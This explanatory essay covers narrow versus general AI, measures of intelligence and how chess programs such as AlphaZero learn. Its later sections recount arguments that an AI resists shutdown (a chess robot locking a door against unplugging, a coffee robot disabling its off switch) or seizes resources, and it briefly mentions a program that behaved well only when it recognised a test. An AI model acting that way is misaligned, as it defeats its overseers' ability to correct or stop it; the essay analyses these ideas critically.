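# Narrow AI and artificial general intelligence: where the line blurs and whether specialised systems can become self-improving

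## What narrow, general and self-improving mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence. Researchers commonly divide these machines into narrow and general systems. A narrow AI system is competent at one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess or driving a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Narrow systems have been in daily use for decades. The answer to whether AGI exists yet, or ever will, depends partly on how it is defined.

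Self-improvement complicates the distinction between narrow and general AI. A long-standing worry is that a machine able to improve its own design would soon surpass its makers in ability. The worry usually concerns general systems, but specialised programs also learn, and some help engineers build other programs. Whether a specialised system could gradually start improving itself depends on what "general" and "improve" mean.

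### Where the terms came from

The phrase "strong AI" is older than "AGI", and it began as a claim about minds. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle distinguished it from weak AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance by testing hypotheses more rigorously. Strong AI holds that a computer with the right program really is a mind. Searle argued against strong AI with the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese answers by following written rules for matching symbols. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* traces his case to the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax (rules for handling symbols) does not suffice for semantics (meaning). Strong AI in Searle's sense might be false even if a program could do every job a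 person does.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil used the same phrase differently. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes a magazine essay in which he defines narrow AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". His examples include software that routes e-mail, diagnoses heart disease and lands aircraft. He defines strong AI as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. Both definitions concern performance, and neither requires consciousness.

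The term "AGI" came out of a search for a book title. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on powerful AI with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 article. He avoided "strong AI" because Searle had already given it a meaning in philosophy, and because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to a program like Deep Blue, IBM's formidable chess computer.

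*Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel's opening chapter in the book *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), describes narrow AI as programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or driving. It describes an AGI as a system that solves complex problems in a variety of domains and controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. This description combines several properties that can exist separately. A program might cover many domains but act only when instructed, while another might run unattended for weeks at a single job.

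Some early definitions of AGI also included self-improvement. The publisher's description of the book lists "self-improving" among the traits of general intelligence, and one entry in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) requires an AGI to improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. Defining the term this way assumes from the start that a system that improves itself is on its way to being general. It is better to treat breadth and self-improvement as separate properties and study actual machines to see how closely the two are linked.

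### Measuring generality

The most ambitious attempt to measure breadth is by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Working from a large stock of existing definitions, they settled on one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and it may be a person, an animal or a program. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

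Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and Υ is its score. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20.

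A chess program earns its reward in chess and does no better than chance almost everywhere else, so its score stays low however well it plays. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the scale runs from the simplest reactive agents up to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, but that nobody can apply the definition directly to a real system. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, since two agents with different strengths may change places in the ranking when the weights change.

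In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues against counting skills, because engineers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. One can then infer little from its score about how it would handle an unfamiliar task. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses this as the speed at which a system acquires a skill, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed.

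Chollet's main illustration is chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have learned it with a general ability that could also have been used to learn many other things. A chess program may instead owe its strength to its designers or to more practice than any person could do. Chollet then attributes the intelligence to the researchers who wrote the program and treats the program as their product. On this view, no level of skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. The doubt seems right for many practical purposes, because a hospital or a safety inspector needs to know what a system can do today, however much training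 it needed.

A machine can score high on Legg and Hutter's measure and low on Chollet's. For example, a system trained on most of what people have ever written may handle a very wide range of tasks but still learn slowly by human standards.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI by levels instead of a single score. Their scheme rates performance and breadth separately, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow. The five performance levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent AGI outperforms half of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a superhuman one outperforms all of them. The researchers rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging, the lowest level. They graded autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous agent. The scheme is easy to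 use, but users still have to choose the tasks and the adults for comparison.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still lists Legg and Hutter's definition among the candidates, alongside a 2019 definition by the computer scientist Pei Wang. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while short of knowledge and resources. The breadth formula has no such condition, because AIXI is not short of either.

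### Whether a line exists

AGI has so many definitions that some researchers doubt the term means anything. In Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, a co-author of a paper against making AGI the field's guiding goal calls the concept an ill-defined thought exercise that draws attention away from better-defined goals. The article cites a poll of experts by the AAAI, a scientific association for AI, in which 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The poll offers limited support for this view because it asked about priorities, and a person can think AGI is well defined and still prefer to work on something else. The subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, is blunter, calling AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance.

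Supporters of the term concede much of this. Goertzel grants that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. Pennachin and Goertzel say that people aren't totally general either, since their brains have special-purpose equipment for vision, movement and social life. For example, most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation. If human ability is uneven, "human-level" cannot be a sharp threshold. In their introduction to a later volume on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel treat the term's precise definition as one of the questions the field has to answer.

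The difference between narrow and general AI can be large even without a sharp threshold. Scott Alexander argues this in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a 2021 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In his example, it makes no sense to ask a formula that scores prisoners for parole to play chess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-learning program, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it could not have learned to invent rockets, because rocket design is not a board game that a program can play against itself. AlphaZero is therefore far broader than the parole formula and far narrower than an engineer. Alexander also describes a DeepMind agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that coped with hide-and-seek and capture-the-flag, which its makers had not taught it.

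He expects learning systems to keep becoming more general by such steps, but this forecast leaves open whether people or the systems themselves will take them. People built AlphaZero's successor, and systems can keep getting broader in this way without any of them ever broadening itself. Pennachin and Goertzel argue that the best way to build one ability in isolation may differ greatly from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind, which is a reason to doubt that narrow successes simply add up to general intelligence.

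European Union legislators have drawn their own line between narrow and general AI by defining a "general-purpose AI model" as one that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

### Actions, models and goals

Breadth of skill is only one respect in which systems differ. A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate the others.

The *action space* of a system is the set of outputs it can produce. The vacuum cleaner can only drive, turn, run the brush and return to the charging dock. A chess program can output legal moves. A program that writes text has a far larger action space, because text includes computer code and instructions to other software.

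A *world model* is what a system represents about its surroundings and uses to predict the results of its actions. The vacuum cleaner has a map of the rooms, its own position on the map and a reading of the battery. The map has no place for the owner's plans or for the shop that sells replacements. (Companies also use "world model" for a separate program that generates artificial scenes for training and testing. "Learned simulator" is a clearer name for that.)

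The *objective* is the quantity that engineers built or trained the system to maximise, here perhaps the area of floor cleaned in a week. A *sub-goal* is an intermediate state that the system pursues because it serves the objective, such as getting through the hall door to reach the bedroom. A system needs very little sophistication to use sub-goals. The General Problem Solver, an early program that Pennachin and Goertzel describe, split a puzzle into smaller and smaller sub-goals until simple rules could deal with each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with rings on pegs, without learning anything.

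*Instrumental goals* are sub-goals that are useful for almost any objective. The standard example is staying switched on, since a machine with a flat battery can neither clean floors nor mow lawns. A household vacuum cleaner returns to its dock because an engineer wrote a rule telling it to. A machine that could plan, and whose world model included the battery, might arrive at the same behaviour from its objective alone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources, continued operation and freedom of action can acquire instrumental value for a system that has none of them as a final goal, but that whether they do depends on the system and its constraints. A vacuum cleaner cannot plan around its off switch if the switch is missing from its world model, or if none of its actions affect the switch. The old argument that a chess machine would resist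 shutdown depends on conditions like these.

*Situational awareness* is a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its use of that knowledge. A vacuum cleaner that knows only its position on a map does not have it. One that did would know, say, that it was a product being tested in a laboratory, and might clean more thoroughly there than in a home. Astral Codex Ten mentions a laboratory program that learned to recognise its testing environment, behaved well there and went back to its faults outside. Such behaviour suggests situational awareness but does not prove it, because a program can do the same by detecting some regular difference between the two settings, without knowing what a test is.

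Situational awareness does not imply consciousness either. When a reader argued that algorithms never become self-aware, Alexander replied that computers without self-awareness already beat people at chess and Go. He also cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether a computer can think is like asking whether a submarine can swim.

### How the systems learn and choose

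In *search*, a program looks ahead by listing its possible actions, working out what could follow each one and scoring the resulting situations. It then picks the action that leads to the best of them. Legg and Hutter remark that even chess reduces largely to brute-force search. The method works best where exact rules determine what follows each action, as on a chessboard but not on a street.

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward. Legg and Hutter compare it with animal experiments, in which a researcher cannot tell a rat what its goal is and so rewards the right behaviour with food. They note that failure is hard to interpret, because the animal may be unable to solve the task or may never have discovered what the task was. A further problem with machines is that training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, whether or not the designers would approve of it.

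In *self-play*, a form of reinforcement learning, a program plays against copies of itself. Its opponent improves as fast as it does, and the games provide unlimited training data. Self-play suits activities in which the rules determine who wins and a game takes very few resources to play.

A *language model* is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, that developers train to predict text. They usually train it further to follow instructions. A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have also trained with reinforcement learning to write out its working at length before it answers. Predicting text is a narrow objective, but it can produce a system with broad competence, because text deals with nearly every subject and a network that predicts it well picks up abilities across many of them.

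### Three kinds of improvement

AlphaZero got much better by playing against itself. Each batch of games changed the values in its network, and its play improved, but the engineers' rule for making those changes and their design for the network stayed the same. This is task learning, in which a fixed learner gets better at its task. In Alexander's description, a learning algorithm goes in, a Go-playing algorithm comes out, and more practice at Go improves the player without changing the method of learning.

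Redesign means changing the learner itself by altering the training rule, the structure of the network, the data or the hardware. Engineers have done most of this so far, though a program can do some of it too. A redesign can be valuable without leading to further improvements. For example, new software might make every later training run a tenth faster but have no further effect.

*Recursive self-improvement* is improvement that raises the capacity to make the next improvement. Whether it speeds up progress depends on how fast the improvements get harder to find, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system takes 100 days to find a better version of itself, and each version finds the next in 10% less time. The rounds last 100 days, 90 days, 81 days and so on, and even an endless series of them would take only 1,000 days in total. Now suppose each round is also 20% harder than the one before,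 because the system finds the easiest improvements first. Each round then takes 8% longer than the last (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08), so progress slows even though each version is better at research than the one before.

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for rapid acceleration in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

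Good's argument makes a first round of improvement plausible, but it includes no estimate of later rounds, which depend on whether the gains exceed the growing difficulty. It also depends less on general intelligence than it appears to. Good assumed a machine superior in every intellectual activity, but the reasoning relies on only one of them, the design of machines. A system with no ability in medicine or conversation would serve as well if it designed AI systems well enough. However, designing AI may itself require wide knowledge, from mathematics to a sense of which experiments are worth running, and a system that did the whole job might not be narrow in any useful sense. Definitions cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on how much of the job specialised systems turn out to be able to do.

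A self-improvement loop can run across several programs and the people who use them. A company might use a language model to write training software and a second system to lay out computer chips, while its engineers choose which results to keep. The next language model might then arrive sooner, and the whole process may speed up even though no part of it has rewritten itself. Conversely, a program can edit its own code without getting any better at making the next edit.

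### Four questions for any system

With these distinctions in place, the same four questions can be put to a chess program, a driverless taxi or a program that edits its own code:

- What can the system do? This covers its action space and the range of tasks at which it is competent.
- What does it represent? A world model may stop at the edge of a board, or it may take in people, computers and the system itself.
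- What goals can it form? The answer includes the objective its makers gave it, the sub-goals it can find for itself, and whether staying in operation could be one of them.
- What can it change about its own making? It may change only its play, or also the method by which it learns, and a change of method may or may not make the next change easier. It also matters how much of the work people still do.

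## Chess programs: how they choose moves and what their self-training changes

Chess programs are the usual example of narrow AI. The best ones play far better than any person, and some reached that level by playing against themselves, without human games to copy. This makes them useful for studying whether skill at one task can grow into something broader. The four programs described here all search ahead, but they differ in how they judge the positions they reach and where their knowledge of chess comes from.

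### Deep Blue and Stockfish

Deep Blue defeated the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credit a chip built for chess search, heavy use of parallel processing, deeper search of selected lines, a complex scoring formula and a database of grandmaster games. The program chose a move in three steps:

1. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. This produced a branching tree of possible continuations.
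2. Where a branch stopped, it scored the position with a formula. People had chosen the features that counted, such as material, king safety and pawn structure, and the score was roughly a weighted sum of them.
3. It worked backwards through the tree on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for Deep Blue. It then played the move with the best score.

A shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, makes this much faster. Suppose the program has already calculated that move A leaves it a pawn ahead whatever the opponent does. It then checks move B and finds a reply that wins a knight for the opponent. It can skip the other replies to B, because that one is enough to make B worse than A. Strong programs also play out any pending captures before they score a position, since a count of the pieces halfway through an exchange is misleading.

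*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, had much the same design for years. Stockfish still searches in much the same way, but a small neural network now scores positions instead of a formula. The network first appeared in version 12, and the Stockfish team removed the old formula altogether in version 16.1. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers) describes the network as "efficiently updatable". A move changes only a few squares, so the program can adjust its last calculation instead of starting again. (On the Elo scale of playing strength, a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.)

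Speed is still Stockfish's great advantage. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 examines over 500 million positions a second. The current version, Stockfish 19, gains up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18 in the developers' own tests.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess entirely from games against itself. DeepMind's engineers gave it the rules, a neural network with random weights and a training method, but no opening book or human games. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a number v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

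AlphaZero's input describes the current board, the seven boards before it, repeated positions, the side to move, castling rights and two move counts that the rules require. Its output encodes each move as a starting square and one of 73 ways to leave it. Fifty-six of these are queen moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), which also serve for rooks, bishops, kings and most pawn moves. Eight are knight moves, and nine are pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. The 64 starting squares give an action space of 64 × 73 = 4,672 encoded moves. Many of these are never possible, such as a knight's jump off the board. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, which leaves 20 moves in the starting position.

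To choose among the legal moves, AlphaZero runs a large number of simulations. Each one begins at the current position and follows the tree down to a position that the program has not yet examined. The rules determine exactly what that position looks like, and the network evaluates it. The program then adds the result to a running average for every move on the path. At each step down the tree it picks the move *a* with the highest value of

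Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations through move a, and P(a) is the probability the network gave that move. The number of earlier visits to the move is n(a), and N is the total for all moves in that position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the full rule, with constants taken from AlphaZero. The factor c is 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652), which stays close to 1.25 for the first thousand visits.

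In an invented example, after 100 visits, move A has an average of 0.60, a probability of 0.50 and 80 visits, while move B has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.10 and 4 visits. A scores 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68 and B scores 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the program examines B next. If three more visits leave B's average unchanged, its score falls to 0.66 and the program returns to A. The program therefore spends most of the search on moves that look good but keeps checking the neglected ones. When the time is up, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

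This selectiveness made up for AlphaZero's slower search, which examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for the Stockfish of the time. In a 100-game match between the two at a minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

Training is a loop:

1. The latest network plays games against itself, with 800 simulations before every move. Some random noise in the probabilities makes it try unlikely moves.
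2. For each position, the program stores the share of visits that each move received, π(a). When the game ends it adds the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
3. Training computers take batches of 4,096 positions and adjust the network's weights θ to reduce the loss, a measure of error.
4. The new weights go back to the machines that play the games, and the loop repeats.

The loss is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖²

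The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network estimated 0.2 and then won, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities p(a) match the visit shares from the search. The third term discourages large weights, and k sets how strongly.

Most of the improvement comes from the second term. A search of 800 simulations usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training moves the guess towards the search result. The next search starts from a better guess and finds better moves again. In tests of a later program on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that networks that used more simulations per move during training improved faster.

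The same method also worked for Go and shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. The training method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network could not output a Go move, because Go requires 362 outputs with different meanings.

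### MuZero

AlphaZero's search depends on an exact simulator of the rules. For MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the simulator in the search with a model that the program learns.

MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns the observed board into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts move probabilities and an expected result, as AlphaZero's network does. To choose a move, MuZero runs the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, but it searches through hidden states instead of actual board positions. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a chessboard, because the network is trained only to predict the moves the search will favour, the rewards and the result.

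After a million training steps, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, and in Go it did slightly better with less computation per position. It also set a record across 57 Atari video games, where its search had no such simulator to use. In Go, the learned model still worked well when the researchers let the program search a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, longer search helped much less, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

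MuZero thus builds its own world model, which is limited to what helps it play. In chess, the program still relies on the real game to determine which moves are legal in the current position and who has won.

### A pawn as a sub-goal

AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game, but the program will still work to win a pawn. Silver and colleagues published ten games from the match with Stockfish, and one has a clear example of this.

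After Black's 63rd move the pieces stood as follows:

- **White (AlphaZero):** king on g5, rook on e6, pawns on a5, c4, f5 and g6.
- **Black (Stockfish):** king on f8, rook on a8, pawns on a6, c5 and g7.

Black's pawn on c5 could not advance, because White's pawn on c4 blocked it. AlphaZero moved its rook to c6, where it attacked both c5 and a6. The black rook was guarding a6, and Black had no move that would also protect c5. AlphaZero could have captured the c5 pawn on its next turn, but it first brought its king back to f4, then took the pawn on move 66. White then had four pawns to Black's two, and no black pawn could stop the c4 pawn from becoming a queen. Stockfish lost four moves later.

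The capture was a sub-goal on the way to a win, but not the turning point. Stockfish was set to resign after evaluating its position as at least nine pawns down for ten moves in a row, so White was almost certainly winning already. The published score lists only the moves, but AlphaZero's algorithm suggests how it found the plan. Simulations that ended with the pawn gone presumably returned higher estimates of the result, so the search explored the rook move that led there more often.

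AlphaZero doesn't always try to win pawns either. In the opening of the same game, it gave up pawns and was two behind after 20 moves. Taking a pawn is worthwhile only when it makes a win more likely.

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero plays better with more time to think, so a longer time limit or a faster computer would also raise its chances of winning. A person in its place might ask for either, but AlphaZero cannot form such a sub-goal, because its input has no information about the clock or computer and none of its 4,672 possible moves affects them. The next section discusses how these limits affect whether a chess machine would resist shutdown.

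### What the networks represent

A chess program's moves are indirect evidence of planning. Researchers have also looked for planning inside the networks, most thoroughly in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off Leela's search and studied whether its network alone considers future moves or only recognises patterns on the current board. Without search, the network still had a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

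The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning line. They removed puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since recognising simple patterns might be enough to solve those, and puzzles that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its network should contain information about the rook's move before it plays the knight move.

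This network is a transformer, like those in language models, and keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. This let the researchers use a test called activation patching. They made a small change to a puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They then ran the network on both versions and copied the values for one square from the changed version into the original run. If the probability of the original puzzle's correct move fell sharply, the network had been using information stored at that square.

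The square of the player's move after next (h4 in the example) mattered far more than most. Patching it midway through the network reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging unrelated square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

Two further tests supported the same conclusion. One component of the network often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate move. Jenner and colleagues set that connection, one of about 1.5 million such numbers, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal values, to identify the later move's destination. It was right 92% of the time, compared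 with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

These results are strong evidence of look-ahead in the positions the researchers chose. These were hard tactical puzzles, most involving sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in the puzzles without sacrifices. The researchers did not work out the exact algorithm or test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs that it does. When Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered to one winning line, the network often switched to another. He also found traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the seventh was near the limit and the results varied greatly with the type of position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*,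 also report that Leela's network reasons along several lines in parallel.

Leela's network can find a winning move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen after each of its layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer selected the winning move but the final output did not, even when checkmate was two moves away. The look-ahead machinery was working normally in these cases, but the last layers shifted the output towards safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal values to reduce this bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. The bias probably helps the network in ordinary games.

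McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to search AlphaZero's network for a wide range of human chess concepts. They found that the network had acquired many of them without seeing a human game, including the advantage of having both bishops. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), this concept shows up most clearly late in training, in the middle and later layers.

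Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people did not already have and chose positions to illustrate each candidate. Four top grandmasters studied the positions and became better at solving others of the same kind. Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, but the result suggests that AlphaZero had learned ideas through self-play that experts did not know but could learn.

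All of this knowledge concerns chess. Researchers looked only for chess knowledge in these studies, so the results cannot rule out other kinds, but the networks never received any information about other subjects. Even within chess, the knowledge can fail in unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and plays without search. Its rating is 2750 at standard chess but falls towards amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Programs that search handle the variant better because they can use the rules to work out the positions that follow from any setup. Stockfish's developers list Chess960 among the areas where version 18 improved.

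### The training curve

AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games of chess. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and 64 more to train the network. AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook Stockfish after four hours, about 300,000 steps into the 700,000-step training. In shogi, it overtook the leading program in less than two hours.

AlphaZero's chess training curve flattens after the first 300,000 steps, which took it from random play to the level of a world-champion program. Judging by the final match, in which AlphaZero scored 64% with 28 wins and 72 draws, the remaining 400,000 steps added only about 100 Elo points. This estimate is approximate because the researchers drew the curve from games at one second a move but played the match at one minute a move.

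AlphaZero's rating probably flattened for several reasons. Silver and colleagues note that perfect play in chess is believed to lead to a draw, and that frequent draws compress the rating scale. The engineers also reduced the size of the weight adjustments during training, in three steps, to a thousandth of the original. And as the network's guesses approach the results of its own search, it has less to learn from that search. The flattening does not prove that AlphaZero had reached its limit, since DeepMind trained earlier Go programs for 100 times as long.

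Self-play contains a feedback loop in which a better network improves the search, and the improved search produces better training targets for the network. In that limited sense it resembles recursive self-improvement, but the system is still only learning a task, and further gains become harder to find.

### What training cannot change

Training changes the numbers in the network and nothing else. Four things stay as the engineers set them:

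- **The rules.** The simulator allows the same moves and recognises the same results throughout.
- **The objective.** A win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.
- **The architecture.** The layers, the connections between them, the inputs and the 4,672 outputs keep the same form.
- **The learning algorithm.** This includes the loss, the method of adjusting weights, the 800 simulations per move and the schedule for smaller adjustments.

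Greater playing strength gives AlphaZero no control over any of these, because the rest of the software never treats the network's outputs as instructions to edit a file, add a layer or redefine a win. During a game, the software uses the move probabilities and the estimated result to guide the search. During training, it compares them with their targets and adjusts the weights. A stronger network produces better probabilities and estimates, but the software uses them in the same ways.

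AlphaZero's moves become its training data, so they indirectly affect its future weights. To steer its own development this way, a network would have to choose moves for their effect on its weights, but its input includes neither the weights nor the training process. Moves that served this purpose at the expense of winning would also tend to do badly in the search, and training would make them less likely.

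People have made the larger changes to these programs. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program, replaced its best network only when a new one beat it by a set margin. DeepMind's engineers dropped that test for AlphaZero and updated a single network continuously. For MuZero, they later replaced the simulator used in the search with a learned model. An automatic optimiser did help with the design by tuning AlphaGo Zero's search settings. But it was a separate program that did not need to be able to play Go, because improving a game-playing program is a different skill from playing the game.

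Stockfish also benefits from what a rival program, Leela, learned through self-play. Stockfish's developers trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions that Leela's network had rescored. But volunteers built this arrangement, and they write the training software, lend computer time and design the new networks. Although Stockfish can beat all of them at chess, it cannot write any of its own code because it can output only an evaluation or a move.

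## Would a chess machine resist being switched off?

AlphaZero has no way to seek more thinking time. But in a well-known argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claims that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

A better algorithm would help a chess machine in every later game, so Omohundro also expects the machine to work on its own software, for the same reason that it would resist being unplugged. If he is right about ordinary chess programs, a specialised system would not need outside prompting to start redesigning itself.

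### Omohundro's argument

In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the edited transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. Neither the goal nor the technology matters. His argument then rests on five premises:

1. The machine's objective covers events in the world, such as the number of chess games it will win from now on.
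2. The machine predicts how its actions will affect those events.
3. Its predictions take in its own power supply. An unplugged machine plays no more games and so wins none.
4. Some of the machine's possible actions make it less likely that anyone will unplug it.
5. The machine chooses the action with the best expected result.

The machine will therefore protect its power supply, unless doing so loses more wins than it saves. In a hypothetical example, a machine would win an average of 1,000 more games if it stayed on, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will unplug it for good tonight. If it does nothing, it will win 900 games on average. Locking the door would take the time of five games but cut the risk to 1%, which raises the average to 0.99 × 995, or about 985 wins, so the machine locks the door even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

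Omohundro applies the same reasoning to changes in the machine's objective. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist being made to also play checkers, because it would then play less chess.

Even a short-term goal can give a machine a reason to stay on. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* describes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot whose only task is to fetch a cup of coffee disables its off switch because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is "dead". A chess machine whose goal covered only the current game would have a similar reason to stay on until the game ended.

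In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related point about resources. He imagines an agent whose only final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. More computing power would help, so the agent might turn the whole Earth into computing material. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, trace the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

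Benson-Tilsen and Soares also built a mathematical model of why an agent would seize resources. The model divides the universe into regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent scores the final state of the universe, but it may be indifferent to what happens in some regions. Extra resources never reduce its options. If it can gather them from a region it is indifferent to, and doing so yields at least as much as it uses, it does at least as well as it would by leaving that region alone, and better whenever the extra resources allow a better action elsewhere. This confirms Bostrom's reasoning for an agent that has an objective over the whole universe, knows the effects of its actions and can act in every region. A chess engine's objective, knowledge and actions are all limited to the board.

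Bostrom and Omohundro both claim that almost any goal would lead a system to protect itself. Gallow tests this with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposing that an agent's desires are chosen at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the agent's present desires. He would put the odds that such an agent favours its own survival at no better than even. This counts against Bostrom and Omohundro's claim, but it matters less for a chess machine, because its objective is not random and it cannot play without power.

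### What an engine can plan

Omohundro's example is a robot, and his definition of intelligence already includes acting in the world. The chess programs people use can't do this, since they search only through legal moves.

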